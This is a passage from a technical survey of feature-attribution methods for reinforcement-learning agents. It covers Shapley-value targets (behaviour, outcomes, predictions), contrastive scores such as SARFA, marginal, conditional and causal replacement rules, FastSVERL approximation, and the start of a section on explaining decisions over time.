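$$\text{FI}_j = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{i=1}^{A} \frac{\overline{|\phi_{j,i}|}}{\sigma(a_i)}$$

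Here $A$ is the number of action dimensions and $\overline{|\phi_{j,i}|}$ is the mean absolute value of feature $j$'s score for dimension $i$ over many states. Dividing by $\sigma(a_i)$, the standard deviation of that action, keeps a dimension with large values from dominating. The result can rank features, but it can't show what a feature does. For the laser robot, it would combine "turn right" and "slow down" into a single positive number. A later section covers how well the ranking predicts the loss of return when a feature is missing.

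### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Beechey and colleagues concluded in 2023 that Shapley values for a policy or a value function don't show how much a feature helps the agent perform. In the extended 2025 version, they distinguish three targets: behaviour (what the agent does), outcomes (what follows from that behaviour) and predictions (estimates of the outcomes). They call the framework SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning).

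Each target has its own characteristic function, the rule for what happens when only the features in a subset $C$ are known. For behaviour, it is

$$v_{\text{beh}}(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(a \mid s')$$

The weight $p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ is the probability that an agent following its policy is in state $s'$, given the known features. This weighting assumes that an agent with partial knowledge acts according to the average of its policy over all the states it could be in. The next section compares other assumptions. For a continuous action, $\mu(s')$ replaces $\pi(a \mid s')$.

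The rule for predictions has the same form, with an estimate of the return in place of the action probability:

$$v_{\text{pred}}(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\hat{V}(s')$$

For outcomes, the agent has to act on its partial knowledge:

$$v_{\text{out}}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_C}\left[G_t \mid s_t = s\right]$$

The policy $\pi_C$ uses the probabilities from $v_{\text{beh}}(C)$ in the state being explained, $s$. In every other state, the agent observes all its features and follows its normal policy, so any change in return must come from the features hidden in $s$. If the feature were hidden everywhere, the score would also reflect mistakes in later states. Beechey and colleagues also define that version, for users who want to know how much a feature matters to the agent's overall performance.

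They show the difference between predictions and outcomes with a gridworld two squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the bottom row (state 1 or 2), passes through the middle row (state 3 or 4) and finishes in the top row. It loses 1 point per move and gains 10 for reaching the top row, with no discounting. North is the best action everywhere, with Q-values of 8, 8, 9 and 9 in states 1 to 4.

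Shapley values can explain the Q-value of North in state 1. When both coordinates are hidden, the agent could be in any of the four states, so the average Q-value of North is 8.5. Revealing that $y = 1$ leaves states 1 and 2, and the average falls to 8. If $x$ is revealed first, the average stays at 8.5, because each column has one state from each row. Revealing $y$ then lowers it to 8. Since revealing $y$ changes the average by $-0.5$ in both orders, $y$ has a Shapley value of $-0.5$ and $x$ has 0.

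But hiding $y$ from the agent doesn't change what it does, because it goes North in every state. It still collects 8 points. The behaviour and outcome scores are 0 for both coordinates. The $-0.5$ only reflects that the bottom row is further from the goal than the average state.

In tic-tac-toe the same kind of attribution doesn't show which squares the agent needs to see to avoid losing. The agent plays X against an opponent that never makes a mistake, and gets 0 for a draw and $-1$ for a loss. An agent that plays perfectly always draws, so its value function is 0 in every state. In the position Beechey and colleagues examine, the opponent threatens to complete a line and the agent must block it by playing in the bottom-centre square. All nine squares score zero for the value function, because the prediction is 0 no matter which squares are hidden. The outcome scores are highest for the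 opponent's two marks, since an agent that couldn't see them might play elsewhere and lose.

### Two junctions with road signs

The 2025 paper also compares all three targets on a single route. A car reaches a junction where a sign points right and lists its destination as 10 miles away. It turns right and comes to a second junction, where the sign points left and says 2 miles. The car loses 1 point for each turn and earns 10 for arriving. At the first junction, left and right lead to equally short routes. At the second, a right turn takes the car off the map and ends the run.

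The features are the sign's direction and distance. The table shows each target's value when the car observes both, one or neither, followed by the Shapley values.

| Junction and target | Both | Direction only | Distance only | Neither | Direction's score | Distance's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: probability of turning right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First: return obtained | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
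| First: predicted return | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second: probability of turning left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second: return obtained | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Second: predicted return | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Either feature is enough to tell the two junctions apart, so they always get equal credit. Without either feature, the car turns each way half the time. At the first junction, this loses no points. At the second, the car gets 9 points half the time and $-1$ the other half, for an average of 4.

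Based on the outcome scores, the road authority should maintain the second sign if it could afford to maintain only one. Someone who saw only the behaviour scores, which are identical at both junctions, would conclude that the two signs matter equally.

Observing a feature can also make the agent perform worse. In another gridworld from the 2025 paper, the agent has to go East from state 1 and North from states 2, 3 and 4. States 1 and 2 have the same $y$ coordinate. In state 2, if the agent observes neither coordinate, it goes North with probability 6/7, because North is right in most of the states it visits, and its expected return is 6.83. If it observes only $y$, it can't distinguish state 2 from state 1, so the probability of North falls to 2/3 and the expected return to 6.5. If it observes $x$, it always goes North and gets 7. The outcome scores are therefore about $+0.33$ for $x$ and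 $-0.17$ for $y$.

Behaviour scores for the best action don't show which other actions became more likely, so they can miss such effects. In a third gridworld, Beechey and colleagues found a state where $x$ contributes more than $y$ to the probability of the best action, but both contribute equally to the return because knowing $x$ also makes the worst action more likely.

Outcome and behaviour scores are most useful together. In a small version of Minesweeper, two unopened squares that hid mines had negative outcome scores. Beechey and colleagues suspected that seeing these squares unopened made the agent more likely to open them. The behaviour scores for opening each square were positive, as expected. They also corrected an error in their 2023 analysis of a simulated taxi, in which they had swapped the scores of the taxi's two coordinates and still found a reasonable-sounding explanation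 for the result.

The early applications differ in which of the three targets they explain. For Liessner's car, the scores explain the policy's action, so they concern behaviour. For the traffic-signal agent of Schreiber, Ramos and Bazzan and the power-grid controller of Zhang and colleagues, the scores explain value functions, so they concern predictions. According to Beechey and colleagues, none of the earlier work explained outcomes.

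### The cost of explaining outcomes

One likely reason is that outcome scores are harder to obtain. Behaviour and prediction scores require only a trained network and a record of the states the agent visited. Outcome scores require the agent's return when it lacks each possible subset of features in a given state. With seven features, as in Liessner's car, there are 128 subsets for each state. On a real road, some of these experiments would mean letting the car brake or accelerate without knowing its speed, so in practice they need a simulator or a learned model.

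*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) replaces the separate calculations with trained networks. To explain behaviour, a network receives states with some features blanked out and learns to predict the full policy's action probabilities. Many states look the same once features are missing, so the network can't match the policy's probabilities for each one. Because it is trained with squared error, it learns the average of those probabilities, which is exactly $v_{\text{beh}}(C)$.

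Explaining outcomes takes two further steps. Beechey and Şimşek first define a single policy that takes the state to be explained and the subset $C$ as extra inputs. It acts on partial knowledge in that state and normally elsewhere. They then train one value network to estimate this policy's return for all states and subsets. Training data are difficult to obtain because old recordings may contain few or no examples of the agent acting on partial knowledge, and collecting new ones takes more time in the environment.

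### Why this action and not another

People who ask why an agent did something often have an alternative in mind. A contrastive target measures how much better the chosen action is than an alternative, instead of measuring the chosen action alone.

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) introduces SARFA, a method developed partly to solve a problem with raw Q-values. Its main example is a chess position in which the engine Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to b6 and traps Black's rook and queen. An earlier method scored each piece by removing it and measuring the change in the Q-value of the chosen move. That method gives White's queen a high score, although the queen has no part in the trap. Losing a queen is bad for White whatever it plays, so removing the queen lowers the Q-values of all moves about equally.

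SARFA combines two terms. The first, specificity, converts the Q-values into shares with a softmax and measures how much the chosen action $\hat{a}$ loses when the state $s$ changes to $s'$:

$$\Delta p = P(s,\hat{a}) - P(s',\hat{a}), \qquad P(s,\hat{a}) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat{a})}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}$$

The second term, relevance, leaves out the chosen action and checks whether the balance among the others has changed. Puri and colleagues compute a softmax over the remaining actions before and after the change and measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical. They convert it into a similarity between 0 and 1 and take the harmonic mean of the two terms, which is low if either is low:

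$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

The relevance term is meant to discount pieces such as Black's pawn on c6. Removing this pawn makes the bishop move to b4 more attractive but doesn't change the value of the bishop move to b6, which Stockfish played. Puri and colleagues therefore consider the pawn irrelevant to Stockfish's move.

Invented Q-values for three moves, with the chosen move first, show how the terms work:

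| Piece removed | Q-values | Drop in chosen move's Q-value | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3, 2, 2 | – | – | – | – |
| queen | 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| knight that protects the bishop | 0, 2, 2 | 3 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.68 |
| pawn | 3, 4, 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

SARFA removes the queen's score and keeps the knight's. The pawn still gets 0.46, because the relevance term reduces its score only slightly. With two alternatives that start out equally good, $D_{KL}$ can't exceed 0.69, so $K$ never falls below 0.59. Chess positions usually offer dozens of moves, so $K$ can fall further, but an agent with three or four actions would get little benefit from this term.

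It is also debatable whether the pawn should score low. In the invented numbers, removing it makes the agent switch to the second move, so the pawn is part of why the agent prefers the first move to the second, even though it isn't part of what makes the first move good. A user who asks "why b6 and not b4?" would want the explanation to include it.

The softmax also makes SARFA depend on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the agent's choices, but it makes the softmax shares more extreme, which changes the scores.

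Puri and colleagues compared SARFA's scores on 100 chess puzzles with the pieces that three strong players had marked as important. SARFA matched the players' choices better than earlier methods, and its harmonic mean matched them better than either term alone. This is evidence that the maps resemble human analysis, but Stockfish may not evaluate a position the way people do. A later section covers the researchers' test of whether the maps help players solve puzzles.

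Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, apply Shapley values directly to a contrast. Their characteristic function is the gap between the Q-values of the best action $a^*$ and an alternative $a$:

$$v(C) = Q^C(s_C, a^*) - Q^C(s_C, a)$$

$Q^C$ comes from an agent trained with only the features in $C$. Shi and colleagues argue that SVERL can't explain why an agent prefers one action to another, because it analyses expected return. This criticism applies to the 2023 outcome scores, but not to behaviour scores, which are computed for each action. Since Shapley values are linear, a user can explain a preference between two actions by subtracting one action's scores from the other's. At the first road junction, the direction on the sign scores 0.25 for turning right and $-0.25$ for turning left, so it contributes 0.5 to the preference for right.

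Their first experiment also shows that a contrast doesn't remove every problem. In a gridworld where moving right is always best, Shi and colleagues report that the second coordinate, which changes when the agent moves right, contributes much more to the decision than the first. But an agent that moves right everywhere doesn't need either coordinate. The coordinates receive these scores because Shi and colleagues set the value with no features known to zero, so the scores must add up to the whole gap between the two actions. In eight of the nine states they list, the gap between the best and second-best actions is 2. If they had used the average gap as the baseline instead, the scores would have added up to almost zero.

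### What explaining a value function can still show

In 2023, Beechey and colleagues wrote that explanations of value functions don't meaningfully relate to performance or behaviour. By 2025, they had included predictions as one of the three targets. An engineer may reasonably ask why a critic predicts a low return, for example when the estimate triggers an alarm or is badly wrong. The $-0.5$ in the gridworld is the right answer to that question.

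Defenders of explaining value outputs have a stronger case when an agent chooses actions by comparing Q-values, because the differences between those values determine what the agent does. In the tic-tac-toe position, the state value of 0 does not reveal the threat. But blocking has a Q-value of 0 and every other move has a Q-value of $-1$, so the difference between them does reveal it.

The same approach partly fixes the gridworld example. North is worth 1 point more than East in all four states, so a contrast between them gives both coordinates a score of 0. North is worth 1 point more than South in the bottom row but 2 points more in the middle row, where going South is a step backwards, so a contrast between these two again gives $y$ a score of $-0.5$ in state 1. A contrastive score can therefore be nonzero for a feature that doesn't affect the agent's choice, because the margin between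 two actions can still vary with that feature.

Beechey and colleagues' dice game is another argument for explaining value functions. The agent rolls two dice and can re-roll either, both or neither. After each decision the game ends with probability 0.5, and the agent gets 1 point if the dice then add up to at least 10. The best policy keeps fives and sixes and re-rolls everything else. When the dice show a 3 and a 6, the 3 has a score of $-0.22$ for the predicted return and the 6 has a score of $+0.23$. In every state of the game, a die has a negative score exactly when the best policy re-rolls it. Beechey and colleagues suggest that prediction scores could help an agent decide what to change.

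The pattern depends on the game. In the dice game, the player can change either die without affecting the other, and a low number is always worth replacing. In the gridworld, $y$ has a score of $+0.5$ in the middle row, but the agent changes it by moving North to the goal.

The case for explaining value functions is weaker when an agent has a separate critic. Remman and Lekkas's robot has one, but after training it would drive the same way without it, because its driving depends only on the network that outputs the two speeds. Attributing the critic's estimate could still help explain what the robot learned during training.

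## What it means to hide a feature from a policy

Shapley values, LIME and occlusion all compare what a policy does with and without a feature. A trained policy's behaviour is undefined when an input is missing, so each method needs a rule for what to put in its place. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the mathematics behind these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and write that this rule is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution.

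### Placeholders, blurred pixels and missing chess pieces

The cheapest rule writes a fixed reference value $r$ into every hidden slot:

$$v_{\text{ref}}(C) = \pi(a \mid s_C, r_{\bar C})$$

$s_C$ denotes the current values of the known features, and $\bar C$ denotes the hidden features. The rule takes one query per subset, but the policy treats the placeholder, such as a gap of zero metres, as a measurement. Beechey and colleagues point out that nothing leads an agent to treat a special value as "missing" unless its training included that value. Using each feature's average avoids extreme values but can still describe a rare situation. For example, a car that is usually either waiting at a light or cruising at 30 metres per second may average 15 but spend little time at that speed.

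Agents that take images as input raise the same problem. The background in Space Invaders is black, so blacking out an alien makes it look as if the player has already shot it. For Atari games, Puri and colleagues describe a gentler method from earlier work, which applies a Gaussian blur around one pixel at a time. This turns the ball in Pong into a smear, but if the policy can still locate the smear, the ball may get a low importance score. Blurring also has no effect on an evenly coloured area, so it can't reveal that an agent moves left because nothing is there.

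In chess, the obvious way to hide a piece is to take it off the board. This changes which moves are legal, so Puri and colleagues compare only the moves that are legal both before and after. This leaves a gap when the hidden piece is the one that moved. If a bishop moved to b6, for example, removing it leaves that move with no Q-value to compare. Removing a king is impossible because chess engines reject the position.

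*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) uses every piece except the kings as a feature and explains Stockfish's estimate of White's chance of winning. Removing pieces sometimes creates an illegal position, for example one where a player is giving checkmate and it is that player's turn. Spinnato's program then gives the turn to the other side, and if the position is still illegal, it records a draw. Both repairs affect the scores. When the program changes whose turn it is, SHAP still attributes the whole difference in the estimate to the missing pieces.

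The method still finds things a chess player would want to know. In one position, a white pawn on f4 gets a score in Black's favour because it blocks a checkmate by White in several of the altered positions. Spinnato warns that such a score is an average over many boards, often unreachable from the actual game, and doesn't measure what would happen if only that pawn were removed. In another position, the best move is a king move, but the method can't give the king any score.

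A thesis on the same problem, *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations*, adapts LIME to move pieces to other squares as well as remove them. On 102 chess puzzles, the adapted method performed about as well as existing ones, and it could also score the king. Moving a piece tests whether its being on that square matters, which is narrower than testing whether the piece matters, but it is the only sensible test for a king.

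### Retraining the agent without the feature

An engineer could train a new agent that never receives the feature, instead of inventing a value for it. Shi and colleagues did this for their contrastive scores. Every output then comes from an agent that has learned to act without that feature.

Beechey and colleagues object that the new agent solves a different problem. Training may not converge when important features are missing. If the original policy was flawed or didn't learn from rewards, a policy trained from scratch may also act very differently from how the original would act on partial information. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, since the seven features of Liessner's car would require 128 training runs.

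In the example of the car with the road signs, even an optimal agent can mislead, because both turns at the first junction lead to equally short routes. A new agent that sees only the distance could just as well learn to turn left at "10 miles".

### Marginal and conditional replacement

The remaining rules keep the original policy and fill the hidden slots with values from states that the agent has visited. Let $p^\pi(s')$ be the share of its time that the agent spends in state $s'$. Marginal replacement uses

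$$v_{\text{marg}}(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s')\,\pi(a \mid s_C, s'_{\bar C})$$

and conditional replacement uses

$$v_{\text{cond}}(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(a \mid s')$$

KernelSHAP estimates the first formula when its background data are the agent's recordings. It runs the policy on states that mix feature values from the current state and recorded ones. The second formula is the behaviour rule from Beechey and colleagues' framework, which averages what the policy did at the recorded moments when the known features had their current values.

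The marginal and conditional formulas agree if the features are independent, but in a policy's recordings they seldom are. Suppose the braking car is travelling at 30 metres per second, and the software hides the gap. Marginal replacement may insert a two-metre gap from a traffic jam, creating a state the car has never been in. Conditional replacement inserts only gaps the car has kept at 30 metres per second.

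Beechey and colleagues also prove that conditional replacement gives the best possible imitation of the policy by someone who sees only the known features. Among all rules $g$ that depend on those features alone, it minimises the expected squared error

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\bigl(\pi(a \mid S) - g(S_C, a)\bigr)^2\right]$$

Conditional scores therefore measure how much each feature helps to predict the action, whether or not the network uses it.

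Most software uses the marginal version. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, the SHAP library's method for tree models, use it by default. *shapr* (2025) describes a package for R and Python that computes conditional values.

Conditional values are harder to obtain. When speed is continuous, the recordings may contain no other moment with exactly the current speed, so the software needs a model of which values occur together. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, trained fast networks to approximate several kinds of Shapley value for classifiers. The networks found the most influential feature about 80% of the time under marginal replacement and 63% under conditional replacement.

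### One right turn, several explanations

In every row below, the car sees the full road sign at the first junction and turns right. The rows differ only in what we assume the car would do with part of the sign hidden, and the middle columns give its probability of turning right in that case.

| Assumed behaviour with missing features | Both | Direction only | Distance only | Neither | Direction's score | Distance's score |
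|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the arrow if it is visible, otherwise picks at random | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Uses whichever feature is visible, picks at random if neither is | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| As above, but a retrained agent has learned to turn left at "10 miles" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

The first two rows are Beechey and colleagues' example, and nobody could choose between them by watching the car drive. The third row adds the unlucky retraining described above, in which the distance seems to make the car less likely to take a turn that it always takes.

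Conditional replacement always produces the second row, which is why both features scored 0.25 in the previous section.

The result of marginal replacement depends on the network. It combines the two real signs, "right, 10 miles" and "left, 2 miles", into two that don't exist on the route, "right, 2 miles" and "left, 10 miles". If the network turns right with probability $p$ at the former and $q$ at the latter, the scores are

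$$\phi_{\text{direction}} = \frac{1 + p - q}{4}, \qquad \phi_{\text{distance}} = \frac{1 - p + q}{4}$$

A network that uses only the arrow has $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, so the direction scores 0.5 and the distance scores 0. For a network that uses only the mileage, these values are reversed. Marginal replacement can distinguish the two networks, which conditional replacement can't, but it relies entirely on how they respond to signs that neither has encountered, so the scores depend on chance if training left those responses to chance.

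Conditional scores also depend on factors outside the current state, such as where runs begin. If half of the car's runs began at the second junction, the first would account for a third of all visits instead of half. Both scores at the first junction would rise from 0.25 to 0.33, although the car's behaviour there hadn't changed.

### The dispute between the two rules

Marginal replacement gives zero attribution to any feature that the policy doesn't use, which its defenders consider essential. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, as summarised by Sarpong and Commey, argue that conditional replacement confuses association with causation, and they recommend marginal replacement for almost all purposes. Conditional replacement can give credit to a feature that a controller ignores, and someone looking for the controller's faulty input would waste time checking that feature.

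Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite view for risk management applications, arguing that marginal replacement evaluates the model where no data exist and can produce implausibly large scores for closely correlated features.

A car with two speed sensors shows how large these scores can get. Suppose the sensors always agree, and the policy has learned the brake command

$$0.02\,v_1 + (v_1 - v_2)$$

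The bracket is always zero, so the car brakes with a force of 0.02 times its speed. At 30 metres per second, with an average speed of 20, the braking command is 0.2 above its average. Marginal replacement attributes $+10.2$ to the first sensor and $-10$ to the second, on a scale where full braking is 1. Conditional replacement attributes 0.1 to each sensor.

The conditional scores better describe how the car drives. But if the first sensor ever reads one metre per second too high, the car will brake with full force, and only the marginal scores give any sign of this. A combination of inputs that never occurred in the recordings can still occur when a sensor fails, so some of the states that marginal replacement tries are not strictly impossible. Others, such as a robot whose hand is in a different place from where its joints put it, can't happen unless a sensor is wrong.

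Beechey and colleagues use conditional replacement because, they argue, a policy's response to an undefined state can't be interpreted. They also consider giving unused features a score of zero less valuable than it looks, because neural networks tend to use all their inputs to some degree. This second argument is weaker, because a user would also want a score close to zero for a feature the network barely uses. Conditional replacement could still give that feature half the credit if it carries the same information as another feature.

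*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) uses two real datasets to argue that neither rule is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application. An engineer studying a policy needs the marginal rule to find out which inputs the network responds to, and the conditional rule to find out which information is enough to predict the agent's behaviour. A chart of SHAP values does not show which rule was used.

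People's reactions to the charts are unlikely to settle which replacement rule to use. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight rules in 3,735 case reviews, in which 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, judged cases with the help of a classifier. The odds that participants called an explanation clear were 1.52 times the average when each hidden feature was drawn separately from its own distribution, and 0.57 times the average when hidden features were replaced with zeros. Conditional replacement raised the odds of greater confidence by 58% compared with no explanation. None of the eight rules reliably improved the participants' accuracy.

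### Causal replacement and a robot with a lever

Bending a robot's elbow also moves its hand. Marginal replacement ignores this link and may combine the current elbow angle with a hand position from another moment. Conditional replacement accounts for the link but applies it in both directions, so knowing the hand's position also changes the likely elbow angle, as if changing the hand's coordinates could bend the elbow.

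Causal replacement follows only the direction in which the physical effect runs. For a policy that outputs a continuous command $\mu$, its rule is

$$v_{\text{causal}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu(S) \mid do(S_C = s_C)\bigr]$$

The $do$ operator, from Judea Pearl's theory of causality, means that someone sets the known features to their current values. This affects only the features that causally depend on them. Many researchers also call marginal replacement "interventional", but they mean an intervention on the numbers that enter the network, whereas $do$ describes an intervention on the physical system. For the road sign, both interventions give the same result because repainting the arrow doesn't change the mileage.

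*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) tested this rule on a robot arm that moves a lever to a target angle. The policy receives eight features: three joint angles, the opening of the gripper, the horizontal and vertical distance from the hand to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. It outputs movements for the three joints and a command to open or close the gripper. The agent trained in simulation, then ran 15 test episodes on the real arm. Remman and colleagues explained three moments from these episodes, in which the arm pushed, grasped and pulled the lever, and used the remaining episodes as background data.

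Causal replacement requires the user to specify which features affect which others. Remman and colleagues put the target angle first, followed by the joint angles, then the gripper and the two distances, and finally the lever's angle. With this ordering, causal SHAP assigned more credit to the joint angles and less to the distances than KernelSHAP did. In the pulling case, the two distances made up over half of KernelSHAP's total for three of the four actions.

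Remman and colleagues prefer the causal scores because the agent controls the joints, and it is hard to control something without knowing where it is. This argument is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't test it. The joint angles gained credit because the ordering placed them upstream of the distances, so the scores partly reflect the ordering the researchers chose. In the grasping case, the lever's angle got the lowest causal score overall. Remman and colleagues call this curious, since the robot has to know where the lever is to grasp it, and they suspect that features earlier in the ordering absorbed its credit.

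The software also forced them to make causal assumptions they didn't believe. The target angle has no causal connection to the other features but still needed a place in the ordering. The joint angles had to count as causes of the gripper's opening, because the program couldn't let both affect the distances without also affecting each other. An engineer knows the mechanics of a robot arm well enough to notice such errors, but they would be harder to notice among the features of a traffic network or a power grid.

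### How much background data marginal replacement needs

A user who has settled on marginal replacement still has to choose how many recorded states to average over. Engelhardt and colleagues found that about five rows were enough, and their experiment also shows how fast the error shrinks as the background grows. For each of the six control tasks, they computed SHAP values for 1,000 states with backgrounds of 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 1,000 rows, and repeated every run five times. They measured the typical difference from the 1,000-row result in units of each action's standard deviation.

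The errors closely follow power laws in the number of rows $N$. The last column applies the fitted law for clustering to five rows.

| Task | Features | Error with random sampling | Error with cluster centres | Five cluster centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon lander | 8 | $0.53\,N^{-0.53}$ | $0.54\,N^{-0.83}$ | 0.14 |
| Swimmer | 8 | $0.38\,N^{-0.60}$ | $0.23\,N^{-0.97}$ | 0.05 |
| One-legged hopper | 11 | $0.50\,N^{-0.51}$ | $0.38\,N^{-0.71}$ | 0.12 |
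| Two-legged walker | 17 | $0.42\,N^{-0.47}$ | $0.36\,N^{-0.64}$ | 0.13 |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | $0.23\,N^{-0.49}$ | $0.15\,N^{-0.57}$ | 0.06 |
| Four-legged robot | 27 | $0.23\,N^{-0.44}$ | $0.12\,N^{-0.43}$ | 0.06 |

Random sampling gives exponents near $-0.5$, as expected for an average of independent draws. Cluster centres usually do better because they cover the whole range of recorded states. Their advantage in convergence speed shrinks in the tasks with more features and disappears for the four-legged robot. Clustering still roughly halves the error for that robot, but adding rows reduces the error no faster than it does with random sampling.

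Five rows are enough to show which features matter most in general, but comparing two features with similar scores in a single state may require more rows.

Because the yardstick is SHAP's own answer with 1,000 rows, a small error shows only that the calculation has converged. For the road sign, two background rows already reproduce the marginal scores exactly, and adding more of the same states would never turn them into the conditional ones. Cluster centres add a small complication of their own. Each is an average of several states, so a centre for a walking robot might combine a left step and a right step into a posture that the robot never takes. (The same paper also hides features from running agents and measures the loss of return, a test of faithfulness that belongs to a later section.)

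### Learning the conditional scores with FastSVERL

Calculating exact Shapley values for $n$ features requires the output for all $2^n$ subsets. Under conditional replacement, each output is an average over the states that the agent visits. Eight features give 256 subsets, and 36 give about 69 billion. Beechey and Şimşek's FastSVERL instead approximates the Shapley values with two neural networks.

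One network learns the characteristic function from states with some features blanked out, as the previous section described. The objection to placeholders doesn't apply to this network, because it trains on them and can learn that they mean "unknown".

The other network takes a state and an action and outputs the scores of all features at once. Its training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Bigl(v(C) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C}\hat\phi_i(s,a)\Bigr)^2\right]$$

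The method averages over visited states, actions and subsets, sampling the subsets in proportion to KernelSHAP's weights. The scores may not add up to the difference between knowing all the features and knowing none, so the method divides the remainder equally among the features. After training, explaining a new state takes a single pass through the network.

Beechey and Şimşek checked the networks' accuracy on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight features and 53 states, where they could compute the exact values. For outcome explanations, every network's mean squared error fell below 0.01. That threshold corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, so it would not by itself guarantee accurate scores for small contributions. Errors also accumulated, and a network that learned from another network's approximations was less accurate than one that learned from exact values.

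The largest test was a Mastermind game with 36 features and at least $2.8 \times 10^{11}$ states. The characteristic network converged after about 1.2 million updates and the score network after about 0.7 million. Both counts were nearly the same as for a game with 24 features and several thousand times fewer states. Training is therefore feasible at this size, but nobody can compute the exact scores to check whether the results are right. A low training loss wouldn't confirm them either, because the score network can perfectly fit the characteristic network's mistakes.

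The scores in one example from the large game are at least plausible. The agent has made four guesses, and the clues from guesses two to four score highest for its next guess. Those clues are enough to work out which letters the code contains. The first guess is now redundant and scores close to zero, as do the empty rows for future guesses.

Beechey and Şimşek also tried leaving out the characteristic network. In place of $v(C)$, this version uses the policy's action probability at one sampled visited state that matches the known features. Single draws are noisy but correct on average. In the small Mastermind game, this version halved the total training time and was as accurate as training on exact values.

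Conditional replacement needs states that the current policy visits, and sometimes only recordings from another policy are available. FastSVERL then weights each recorded state by the ratio

$$\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy that made the recording. Actions that the current policy would take more often thus count for more. In the small Mastermind game this reduced the error, but fresh data from the current policy gave better results. The ratio covers only one action, whereas how often an agent reaches a state depends on all the actions that led there. No weighting can supply states that are missing from the recordings altogether.

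While a policy is still training, its explanations have to keep up with what it learns. Beechey and Şimşek updated the explanation networks alongside an agent learning the small Mastermind game and measured the error of the scores for its predicted return. When they updated the explanation networks once or twice per policy update, the error rose sharply just as the agent's performance improved most, which is when a developer would probably most want to know what it had learned. With 10 or 50 updates per policy update, the error stayed fairly low, but the explanation networks needed many more training steps than the agent.

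## Explaining decisions that unfold over time

Suppose an agent in a maze picks up a key at step 3 and uses it to open a door at step 40, which ends the run and earns 1 point. Its policy opens the door whenever the features "at the door" and "has key" both equal 1. Explaining the probability of opening the door at step 40, using a baseline where both features are 0, gives each feature a Shapley value of 0.5.

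These scores are correct, but they cover only what the agent observed at step 40. They don't show that it has the key because of what it did at step 3. An attribution for step 3 doesn't connect the two steps either. "Key within reach" would probably get a high score for the action of picking up the key, but it would get the same score if the key fitted no door in the maze.

Using the agent's own recordings as background data makes the key look almost irrelevant. The agent holds the key in 37 of the 40 recorded states and is at the door in only one, so under marginal replacement "at the door" scores 0.94 and "has key" scores 0.04. The key's score would be even lower if the agent picked it up earlier.

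Outcome scores, which measure how the return changes when the agent lacks a feature, could show that step 3 mattered. But the engineer would have to compute them at step 3, and so would already have to suspect that step.

The gap matters most after an accident. Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, describes a warehouse robot that stops unexpectedly, causing a worker to collide with it, and argues that LIME and SHAP can't reconstruct the sequence of decisions behind such an incident. The argument is sound, but Temel's figures add little to it, because the 0% both methods get for the completeness of their record over time is an estimate based on their design, not a test result. An operator could easily complete the record by storing SHAP values for every step, but it would still consist of separate explanations with nothing to connect them.

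### Inputs that carry history

Some policies receive part of their past as input. Agents that play Atari games usually get the last four frames, each 84 by 84 pixels, because a single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving. This makes 28,224 inputs, and KernelSHAP would by default give a score to ten of them.

Each screen position appears four times in the stack, once per frame. If a method hides the ball in only one frame, the policy receives a ball that vanishes and comes back. Adding the four saliency maps together gives a readable picture but discards the order of the frames, which is needed to infer the ball's speed. At step 40, the stack covers only steps 37 to 40, so an event at step 3 can affect the action only through something still on the screen, such as a key icon.

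A recurrent network can remember for longer. At each step it updates a list of numbers called the hidden state and passes it to the next step. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) describes three ways for an attribution method to treat this memory. The table applies them to a version of the maze in which the agent can't observe whether it has the key and has to remember picking it up.

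| Treatment of the memory | Score of the door in view at step 40 | Score of the past |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the hidden state fixed | 1.0 | none |
| Treat the hidden state as one extra feature | 0.5 | 0.5 for the hidden state as a whole |
| Hide past steps and rerun the network | 0.5 | 0.5 for step 3 |

Only the last option identifies step 3.

### TimeSHAP

TimeSHAP extends KernelSHAP to whole sequences. It arranges the input as a matrix $X$ with one row per feature and one column per event, and replaces hidden entries with each feature's average from the training data. To score events, it hides entire columns:

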